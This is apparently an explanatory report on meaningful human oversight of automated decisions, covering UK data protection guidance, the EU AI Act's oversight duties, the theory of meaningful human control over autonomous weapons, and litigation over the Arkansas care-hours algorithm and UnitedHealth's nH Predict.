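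The ICO published this guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the regulator expected to finish the guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the details could change. A statutory code of practice will follow, probably in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant.

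### Adding a reviewer to escape the safeguards

The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a firm could hire someone to click "approve" and claim to be exempt from them. It would then no longer give the people affected an explanation or an appeals process. Lawyers worried about this long before the 2025 Act. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern.

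According to the ICO, adding a nominal reviewer doesn't change whether a decision is solely automated, because the legal test is whether the reviewer has real influence. European regulators' 2017 guidelines on the GDPR likewise said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. In 2019 the ICO said that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The 2025 Act put the requirement into the statute by adding the word "meaningful".

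The reply is convincing as law, but the ICO's own findings on recruitment cast doubt on whether organisations comply. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools thought the tools only supported their decisions. These employers required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and choose whom to take forward, but the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look properly at low-scoring candidates.

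In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though she clicked the button for each one. A successful candidate for the same job may have had a careful human decision. This is the mixed process that Binns and Veale described, and again the people with less favourable scores get the least human attention.

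Employers had given these managers a role on paper and often believed it was a real one. So employers don't always appoint a nominal reviewer to deceive people. She may be conscientious but have too many cases. If one person had to approve 3,500 flagged names in a 37-hour week, she would have 38 seconds for each, while reading someone's notes might take 15 minutes.

A regulator can find such cases by asking for records, timings and the number of outputs that reviewers changed. A low override rate alone is weak evidence, because a good tool rarely needs correcting. Adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches would be more informative. Researchers have studied whether reviewers catch a tool's errors in child-protection screening in Allegheny County. A rejected job applicant can't make any of these checks. She may not know that a tool scored her, and the firm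 that would have to tell her denies making automated decisions.

In one respect, the 2025 Act reduces the temptation to claim human involvement falsely. Under the old rule, a firm could not automate a significant decision unless an exception applied, so claiming human involvement could make the difference between a lawful process and an unlawful one. A firm using ordinary data can now automate openly if it provides the four safeguards, which may cost less than employing people to pretend to check. The prohibition remains for health data, so firms using it still face that temptation.

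According to LOTI's report, decisions outside Article 22 are often still subject to human review and transparency obligations, under general data protection law or the rules for public bodies. A council that wrongly claims human involvement therefore still has some duty to explain itself.

With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can make regulations under Article 22D on whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. Ministers could narrow the loophole, for example by providing that approving decisions in bulk does not count, or widen it by declaring a cursory check sufficient.

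### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

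Human involvement can free an organisation from the rules in Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act makes it one of the requirements, so a company gains no exemption by adding a nominal reviewer. Article 14 of the Act also covers system-level oversight, such as monitoring for faults and stopping the system, which the British test for meaningful involvement leaves out. Its main limitation is that it concerns what people are able to do rather than what they actually do. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a well-trained overseer can still be too busy to use these powers.

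High-risk uses under the Act include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for essential public services. SCHUFA's scores would fall under the first. A falls tool might come under the second, though a council could argue that choosing whom to phone first isn't the same as deciding who is eligible. The Act exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task. SCHUFA made a similar argument and lost. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it could not apply to a falls score.

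These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

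The Act doesn't bind an English council running a service in England, but a supplier that also sells its tool in the EU will have to build in oversight features for its customers there. English councils could ask for the same features when they buy the tool. The most useful for a falls programme would be access to the low scores and a way to add a missed person to the list, both missing from the call centre's spreadsheet.

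## Autonomous weapons and the theory of meaningful human control

The legal test of human involvement concerns one person's part in one decision. Meaningful human control is a wider ethical requirement that a system respond to human reasons and that some person be accountable for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate about weapons. A British campaign group called Article 36, named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful, used it in a 2013 paper on British policy. The group wanted people to control each individual attack, which is a stricter requirement than a general promise that humans would stay in charge.

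*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the principle as a response to three objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that machines can't yet make the distinctions the laws of war require, such as telling a fighter from a civilian. The second is that it is wrong to let a machine decide whether someone dies, however well it does so. The third is that when such a weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame, which is called a responsibility gap. Human supervision could address the first and third objections. The second is addressed only if a person actually makes the decision to kill, so it matters which step counts as that decision.

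### Target, area or order

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The weapon compares what its sensors detect with target characteristics that someone defined beforehand.

Suppose a commander launches an armed drone at 6am. It circles over an area ten kilometres square for four hours and attacks any vehicle that matches the profile of a rocket launcher. At 8.40am it destroys a truck. If the decision was to attack that particular truck, the drone made it. But the commander chose the area and the hours, which determined what the drone could find, and she or her superiors had already ordered the use of this drone with this profile.

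Scholars disagree about which of these choices a person has to make. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Asaro insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks the order to deploy can be enough if commanders follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, because they will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend.

The laws of war make Roorda's view harder to accept for the drone than for some other weapons. An attack must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value. That depends on who is near the truck at 8.40am, which the commander can't know at 6am. If she had sent the drone to one empty bridge for five minutes, she would have known almost everything that mattered. A commander makes more of the decision herself when she limits the drone to a smaller area and a shorter time.

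In January 2026 the chair's draft at the UN talks again described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify", as well as select and engage, a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Some delegations had worried that including identification would narrow the category. If a weapon must do all three to count, a government could argue that its own is exempt because an analyst identified the targets in advance. A council makes a similar argument when it says its falls tool decides nothing because a manager chose the threshold.

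### The talks after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and on 4 September 2026 it agreed on elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair lists these elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. They include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures on responsibility, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects.

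The experts reached consensus by accepting weaker wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text leaves out ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Without explainability and traceability, it would be harder to find out after an attack why a weapon selected its target and who was responsible.

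The treaty's members agreed in November to develop an instrument within two years but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting treaty negotiations at once. Their proposal failed because any one of the 128 members can block a decision, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

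The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. But no treaty specifies what human control of them requires, and a government can accept the principle while defining it to require very little.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to make the principle specific enough for engineers and policymakers to use. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that someone is responsible for an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason would have led the person to act differently. A man with a severe phobia of going outside fails this condition if he sees someone in the street who needs help and recognises that he should go, but can't. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing, for example.

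When a commander uses an autonomous weapon, the weapon becomes part of the process that leads to her action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore adapt both conditions to cover systems as well as minds.

The first becomes tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a commander would not attack a building with children inside. Even if the weapon correctly reports that there are none, it passes the test only if it would have detected any children and held its fire.

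A system can give correct results for a long time and still fail this test. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies well, but it had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Accuracy figures from familiar cases would not reveal this mistake.

The reasons can come from designers, lawmakers or the public as well as the operator, so an automated car should obey the traffic rules even when its passenger is in a hurry. How responsive the system must be depends on where people use it, so a care robot should react more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. People can also help a system track these reasons by changing its surroundings. For example, separate lanes would keep cyclists away from a car that can't cope with them.

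The second condition becomes tracing, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be there when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

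Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. A weapon's programmers may fully understand its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. The condition then fails because no individual both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use.

This is also their main disagreement with Roorda. They accept that a commander can be in control of an attack that happens later and far away, but doubt that following a procedure gives her the understanding she needs. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy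 could take it over, and how well trained its operators are. A general could easily follow the procedure without knowing these things.

### A person with a button and a system without one

Suppose an operator has ten seconds to press a button whenever a light comes on, and pressing it launches a missile. She has no picture of the target. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is a gate, because no missile launches unless she presses the button.

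If a school bus were standing where the rocket launcher should be, the light might still come on and she would still press the button. Her presence doesn't make the attack respond to the fact that the target is a bus, so tracking fails unless the software can recognise the bus by itself. She also can't satisfy tracing, because she doesn't know what makes the light come on. Someone else might, such as an engineer who understands the sensor and accepts responsibility for its use, but then the control comes from the engineer rather than from her pressing the button.

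A ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot could still meet both conditions for meaningful human control. For example, the captain might switch it on for ten minutes, in open sea and away from air routes, after seeing tests that show which aircraft it mistakes for missiles. She would also know that she will have to answer for it if an airliner strays into range.

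Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for such cases in principle. They are much less optimistic about robots that choose targets in a town. Such a robot would have to distinguish a civilian from one who appears to have joined the fighting, and in 2018 they thought that existing systems could not. Their theory therefore doesn't require a person to approve every attack, but it still rules out most of the uses that worry campaigners.

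Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to attack civilians is in control of it, which is why she is guilty of a crime.

### Whose reasons a falls tool should follow

Nozick's test is easy to apply to the council's falls tool, which predicts notes about falls rather than falls. If a woman has a fall that nobody records, her score doesn't change. If she starts getting weekly visits, her score may go up even though she is no more likely to fall. The tool may be relying on the amount of contact with services, much as an image classifier can rely on the snow behind wolves to identify them.

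The tool's output also has to reflect somebody's reasons, and the people involved want different things. The council wants fewer falls and lower costs. Care staff want to help the people who would benefit most. A resident may care more about staying in her own home than about avoiding every fall.

It makes sense to prioritise different people's reasons at different steps. The resident's own reasons should matter most in choosing a service, and the phone call lets her express them. When the council chooses whom to phone, it hasn't heard from her yet and has to act for everyone who might need help. The tool's choices should therefore be based on reasons the council could defend to a resident it missed, such as her likely benefit and her equal claim to an offer, and not on the council having more notes about her neighbour.

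Tracing is harder to satisfy because the relevant knowledge is divided between the technology company, which understands its software but doesn't run the service, and the council's manager, who runs the service without fully understanding the software. If a woman with a low score breaks her hip, each could sincerely blame the other.

The council could fix this by making one manager answerable for missed cases. The supplier would have to tell her how the software makes mistakes, and staff would have to check a sample of unflagged people so that she knows how often the tool misses someone. She would also need the authority to change the threshold or suspend the tool. The tool might still miss people, but she could explain to the woman's family why the council accepted that rate of misses and what it was doing to reduce it. She could fairly be blamed if she had never asked for the rate.

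### Four properties to design for

Tracking and tracing are abstract, which makes them hard for an engineer to turn into a specification. In 2022 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties to make them more concrete. The table applies each property to the falls tool, using illustrative examples that are not theirs.

| Property | What it could mean for the falls tool |
|---|---|
| People specify the conditions, including moral ones, under which the system may operate, and it stays within them | The tool gives no score to anyone with too few notes, and staff contact those people another way |
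| People and the system have suitable and compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The caller knows that the score predicts a note about falls, and the tool records when someone is already getting help |
| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | Nobody blames the caller for people who were never on her list |
| Clear links connect what the system does with people who know they are responsible | Each list carries the threshold, the version of the model and the name of the manager who approved them |

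The first property extends an idea from automated driving, where engineers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car can operate. Designers might still rule out driving through a crowded market, for instance, even if the car could do so safely.

The third protects people as well as systems. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the established term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system failure she could not have prevented. A manager who is named as responsible can end up in this position if she lacks the information and authority to prevent failures.

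### Measuring how much a person contributes

Douer and Meyer try to calculate how much of an outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. Their measure is:

human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the final outcome and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. If the output always determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the human share is zero.

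Suppose a machine labels half of all objects "target" and half "not a target". An operator then decides whether to attack, and she goes against the label one time in ten, equally often in each direction. Before anyone sees the label, whether she will attack is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who has seen the label can predict her choice nine times out of ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her share is 47%.

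| How often the operator departs from the label | Uncertainty left, in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 100% |

The bottom row shows why a high share doesn't establish meaningful control. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%, although her attacks would not respond to any reasons. Another operator might have the most valuable job in the system and score 1%, because she overrules the machine only once in a thousand cases, each time to spare a school.

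Douer and Meyer exclude the coin-tosser from their calculations by assuming a rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. They also assume that she and the machine have independent information. In their main example, one object in five is a target. Her share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. If the two are equally good, her share is 40% to 60% when both are accurate and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

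Her values matter as well as her skill. When the machine is three times as good as she is, her share is under 10% if she and the designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. If they disagree strongly, her share rises to 40–50%, because she has reason to distrust advice based on different priorities.

The model gives the same result whether the operator must approve an attack or can only stop it, because she makes the same choice from the same information. But the model leaves out time, and in practice an operator who has ten seconds, or who has left the room, contributes very differently in the two arrangements.

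The calculation also counts everything upstream as part of the machine. In the falls programme, it fairly gives the caller no share in choosing whom to phone, but it also gives none to the manager who set the threshold, although she affected more people than anyone else. The measure is useful for finding out whether a reviewer makes any difference, but not for deciding who should answer for the result.

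Douer and Meyer conclude that rules requiring a human in the loop can mislead. As machines improve, they argue, organisations will have to choose between running them without an operator and limiting their use. Any operators kept on who contribute almost nothing will mainly be there to satisfy regulators and take the blame. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes a similar paradox, in which organisations automate to avoid human error, cost and delay, and then bring people back to supervise. Organisations have more options than Douer and Meyer suggest, because people can also control a system by setting its limits, testing it and stopping it.

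### Is the idea too vague?

Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" can find plenty of evidence in the UN talks. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The group's December draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), kept that wording, but by the end of the talks it had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" attached to both terms. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new version because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

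States agreed on the words but not on what they meant. Turkey said the words set no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia said that human control was important and that each state should decide what form it takes, which would mean that a state could hardly fail to comply.

One defence of "meaningful control" as a standard is that law often relies on broad terms. The ban on disproportionate civilian harm is no more exact, yet it still rules out some attacks. Courts and officials make broad terms more precise by applying them to cases, but this requires published decisions, and armies rarely publish how they choose targets.

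Tracking and tracing are useful conditions because a system can clearly fail them. An engineer can test tracking by showing the classifier a husky in the snow, and an investigator can test tracing by asking a commander what her weapon mistakes for a tank. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people still have to decide which reasons are relevant and how much responsiveness is enough. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) also finds an ambiguity in how writers have used the concept of meaningful human control, and tries to resolve it so that designers can apply the concept.

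The example of the commander who attacks civilians is hard to square with the definition of tracking. Her weapon counts as tracking because it follows her terrible reasons, but the definition refers to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", which would include reasons not to attack civilians. It would be clearer to ask separately whether a system does what the responsible people intend and whether their intentions are defensible. A falls tool could pass the first test and fail the second if a council deliberately aimed it at the residents whose care costs the most.

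### When people's reasons conflict

A commander may want to fire quickly to protect her own soldiers, while the law requires her to check for civilians. No weapon can respond fully to both reasons. The theory requires the system to track the relevant reasons but does not rank them, so a critic could say it leaves out the hardest part, which is how to weigh reasons that conflict.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would partly agree. They treat the choice of whose reasons a system should follow as a moral and political one that people have to make before engineers can build anything. Requiring an answer is still useful, because a team that has to write one down will notice if nobody asked the residents or if it left the choice to the supplier's default settings.

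Another way to deal with a conflict is to keep the machine out of situations where it arises. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. The working paper, ICRC (2026), also recommends restricting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. No autonomous weapon would then have to determine whether a man with his hands up was surrendering. A weapon might still have to detect people near a tank, so the proposal would remove only some of the hard judgments.

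### Control that nobody can exercise

Because the theory allows control without an operator, a government could misuse it by launching thousands of weapons that nobody can recall, naming a general who has read the manual as the person responsible, and claiming that the weapons are under meaningful human control. Wilson and colleagues' term "humanwashing" would fit this.

Under the theory, a general's willingness to take the blame does not give people meaningful control over an autonomous weapon. It satisfies at most half of the tracing condition and does nothing to satisfy the tracking condition. To satisfy tracking, the weapon itself has to recognise reasons to stop, such as a bus full of refugees driving into the area after launch. If it can't, its users have to keep it to places where no bus could appear.

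That answer depends on people having foreseen the bus. They will sometimes fail to foresee what happens, and then only someone who can intervene can prevent the harm. It therefore seems wise to add a practical requirement to the theory that someone must be able to stop the system in time wherever circumstances could change between launch and attack. A draft considered at the final expert session came close to this by including the ability to deactivate a weapon and an assurance that only a human could change its targets or mission. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep both.

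Armies have a serious objection to such a requirement. An enemy can jam the radio link to a weapon, which is why a weapon that works without one is useful. If the weapon must return or shut down whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. A rule could allow a few minutes of operation without contact against a missile at sea and none over a town, but soldiers could still lose a battle because of it.

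A council can't use jamming or time pressure as an excuse for weak human control, because nobody is jamming its falls tool and weeks may pass between a score and a phone call. If nobody can add a person the tool missed to the list or suspend a faulty model, that is because of how the council and its suppliers designed the service.

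## Algorithms that set care hours and nursing stays in the United States

An organisation can keep staff involved in a decision but take away their power over it. In two American systems, trained staff assessed people or followed their progress but reportedly had little say in how much care those people got. One system set hours of help at home in Arkansas until a court stopped it. The other, nH Predict, estimates how long patients will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It is the subject of a lawsuit in which no court has yet decided the main facts.

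### A survey in place of a nurse's judgment

Arkansas pays for caregivers to visit disabled and older people at home, so that they don't have to move into full-time care. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, funds this care. Before 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of help they should get each week, according to The Markup (2020).

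The state then brought in a survey and an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse still visited and asked, for instance, whether the person needed help with eating or using the bathroom. The algorithm used the answers to sort people into groups with similar needs, and each group had a fixed number of hours. The nurse could no longer add hours for someone who seemed to need them.

Suppose two women give the same answers about eating and washing, but one lives with a healthy husband and the other lives alone up a flight of stairs. If the survey doesn't ask about these things, or the algorithm doesn't use the answers, both women get the same hours. A nurse who sees the stairs can't add hours because of them. Because the groups are fixed, a single different answer can also move someone into a lower group and reduce her hours by the full difference between the two.

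The state had a reasonable case for a fixed method, because two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs, and an applicant who gets on well with her nurse may do better than one who doesn't. But the state could have kept the algorithm's figure as a starting point and let nurses depart from it if they recorded why. Managers could then have compared the nurses' reasons and learned where the groups fitted people badly.

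### The cuts and the court case

The new system cut hours for nearly half the people on the programme, according to the online publication Tech Policy Press. The people who sued the state alleged that their own hours fell by an average of 43% (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017, Justia). A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours of help a week to about 23, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. The plaintiffs' average may not be typical of everyone whose hours fell.

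Some of the cuts were mistakes. According to The Markup, advocates discovered during the litigation that the company implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes. The algorithm's designers may have intended the other cuts. In *Automating Medical Mayhem*, an opinion piece by a doctor, Feldstein (2018) writes that even the officials who introduced the algorithm could not easily explain the reductions.

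A nurse who knew her patient could have noticed that the new hours were too few, even if she did not know that the software mishandled diabetes. The Arkansas nurse met everyone the algorithm assessed, unlike the caller in the English falls programme. She had much of the information she needed, but the state had removed her authority to act on it.

The plaintiffs in *Ledgerwood* were low-income people with profound physical disabilities. They asked the courts to declare the new rule invalid and won a temporary order against it, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld in November 2017. By June 2018 a judge had halted the algorithm's use, as Feldstein reports. The plaintiffs argued mainly that the department had adopted the rule without proper public notice. The courts could therefore stop the system without deciding how many hours anyone needed, and their rulings don't establish that nurses'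 decisions were more accurate.

### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger disabled people. About half of those eligible choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits under a contract with the government. UnitedHealth Group owns the largest of these insurers. In 2020 the group bought naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital, for $2.5 billion.

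According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then estimates how long the patient will stay and when she will be discharged. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the tool estimates how much function a patient may regain, her chance of going back to hospital and the help she will need at home.

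An estimated length of stay is based on how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long this patient needs to stay. Some of those patients will have left because they had recovered, others because a relative could look after them or because their insurer stopped paying. If their median stay was 17 days, about half stayed longer. A patient who still can't climb her own stairs on day 17 may be in that half, in which case she still needs to stay even though the estimate was sound.

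### When the estimate becomes a target

The plaintiffs allege that the company set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the projections. Their source is an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. UnitedHealth denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

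If there was such a target, it would make more sense as an average across patients than as a limit for each one, because 1% of a 17-day stay is only about four hours. Suppose a staff member has 20 patients with projected stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total. She could then go over by 3.4 days. One patient who needed five more days would take her past the limit unless another left early. She could override the tool for any particular patient, but once she had used up the 3.4 days, any further extension would mean a shorter stay for someone else or a worse appraisal for her.

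A target like this also makes it impossible to judge the tool by how often staff follow it, because they may agree with it either because it is right or because they could lose their jobs for disagreeing. The predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If the insurer stops paying on the projected day, many patients will leave then, and the tool will appear accurate. If the developers later retrain it on those records, it will predict that similar patients need only short stays.

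Insurers have legitimate reasons to monitor lengths of stay. Medicare pays for a nursing facility only while a patient needs daily skilled care that she can't practically get elsewhere, and UnitedHealth notes that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. But an insurer could track how many patients return to hospital soon after discharge and have a second clinician check a sample of the longer stays. Staff would still have to justify extending a stay, but they would not have to avoid extensions.

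### UnitedHealth's account of who decides

UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage. According to the company's February 2026 memorandum, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals. About 1,500 of them work with patients already in a facility. Coordinators can approve further care but can't refuse it. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors. The director reviews the patient's clinical information and applies Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict.

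In principle this is a good design, because it has a doctor make the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm and lets less senior staff approve care without delay.

But UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a patient should stay. The coordinator has the final say on the schedule, and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. Still, the schedule affects coverage because each review is a chance to end it, so the tool can influence the result even if the doctor who decides each case never sees its prediction. In a hypothetical case where one review in ten leads to a denial, a patient with three reviews in three weeks has a 27% chance of losing coverage in that time, while a patient with seven has a 52% chance.

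The alleged target would also affect cases before the doctor is involved. A coordinator who is over her limit can't deny care herself, but she can refer more patients to the doctor, who can deny it. Checking whether this happened would require comparing referral rates before and after the target was introduced, and among coordinators who were close to missing it.

UnitedHealth's account comes from two naviHealth employees' sworn declarations and has not been tested at trial. The memorandum gives the number of medical directors and the length of their training, eight to twelve weeks, but not how many cases each one reviews in a day. Without that figure, readers can't judge whether the individual review it describes is feasible. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that plaintiffs in a lawsuit about another insurer, Cigna, allege that its PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one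 a second. If so, the doctors who made those denials can't have read the files.

### The lawsuit in 2026

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. The table lists their main allegations beside the replies in the group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and in the February memorandum.

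| Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's reply |
|---|---|
| The company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end or refuse coverage | Only doctors deny coverage, and they don't rely on the tool |
| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the projection and faced discipline if they departed from it | Denied |
| Patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, which shows that the tool is inaccurate | Denied; the figure appears to cover other insurers' plans too |
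| When patients win an appeal, the company starts the process again and issues a new denial | Denied |

In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Two claims about the insurance contract survived. They concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept its promise to customers that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

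The case may therefore depend on what it means for a doctor to make a decision, much as the SCHUFA case depended on how far a bank relied on a score. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers make an unusual argument for damages: customers overpaid for their insurance because it didn't include the clinician review they were promised. On that theory, a customer could have lost money even if the tool was right about her.

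In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. The company did not have to disclose the source code or the data. The judge left open whether the tool determines coverage. She cited a Senate investigation which reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding, by a Senate committee's majority staff, can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the new company managing the cases.

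The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied by using nH Predict, but the court has not yet certified the class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around December 2027.

### Rules that require a clinician to make the denial

Federal rules already require a doctor or another suitably qualified health professional to review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. STAT reporter Casey Ross told the radio programme Marketplace that after his investigation, Medicare barred insurers from using their own proprietary algorithms to make these decisions. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance that allowed insurers to use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but not to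 end care based on that prediction alone.

Several states have passed their own laws on denials of care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed clinician deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such a denial personally and use independent judgment. However, the Medicare Act overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and it overrode most of the claims in the Lokken case. The state laws can protect people with other kinds of insurance, but probably not most of the older patients whose stays nH Predict estimates.

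A law that requires a clinician to make each denial prevents software from refusing care without human review. It also gives patients a person whose reasons they can challenge. But UnitedHealth says its doctors already make every denial, so if that is true, such a law would change little there. If the plaintiffs are right about the target, the problem started with coordinators, who could approve care but not deny it. A stronger rule would also prohibit insurers from judging staff by how closely they follow a prediction, and require insurers to report how long clinicians spend on each denial.

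The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) summarises an argument by Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, that regulators should require safety checks before insurers use software to approve, deny or shorten care. Such checks could have found the mistake about diabetes in Arkansas before anyone lost hours because of it. They would be less likely to reveal a staff target, because an insurer can introduce one after the software has passed.

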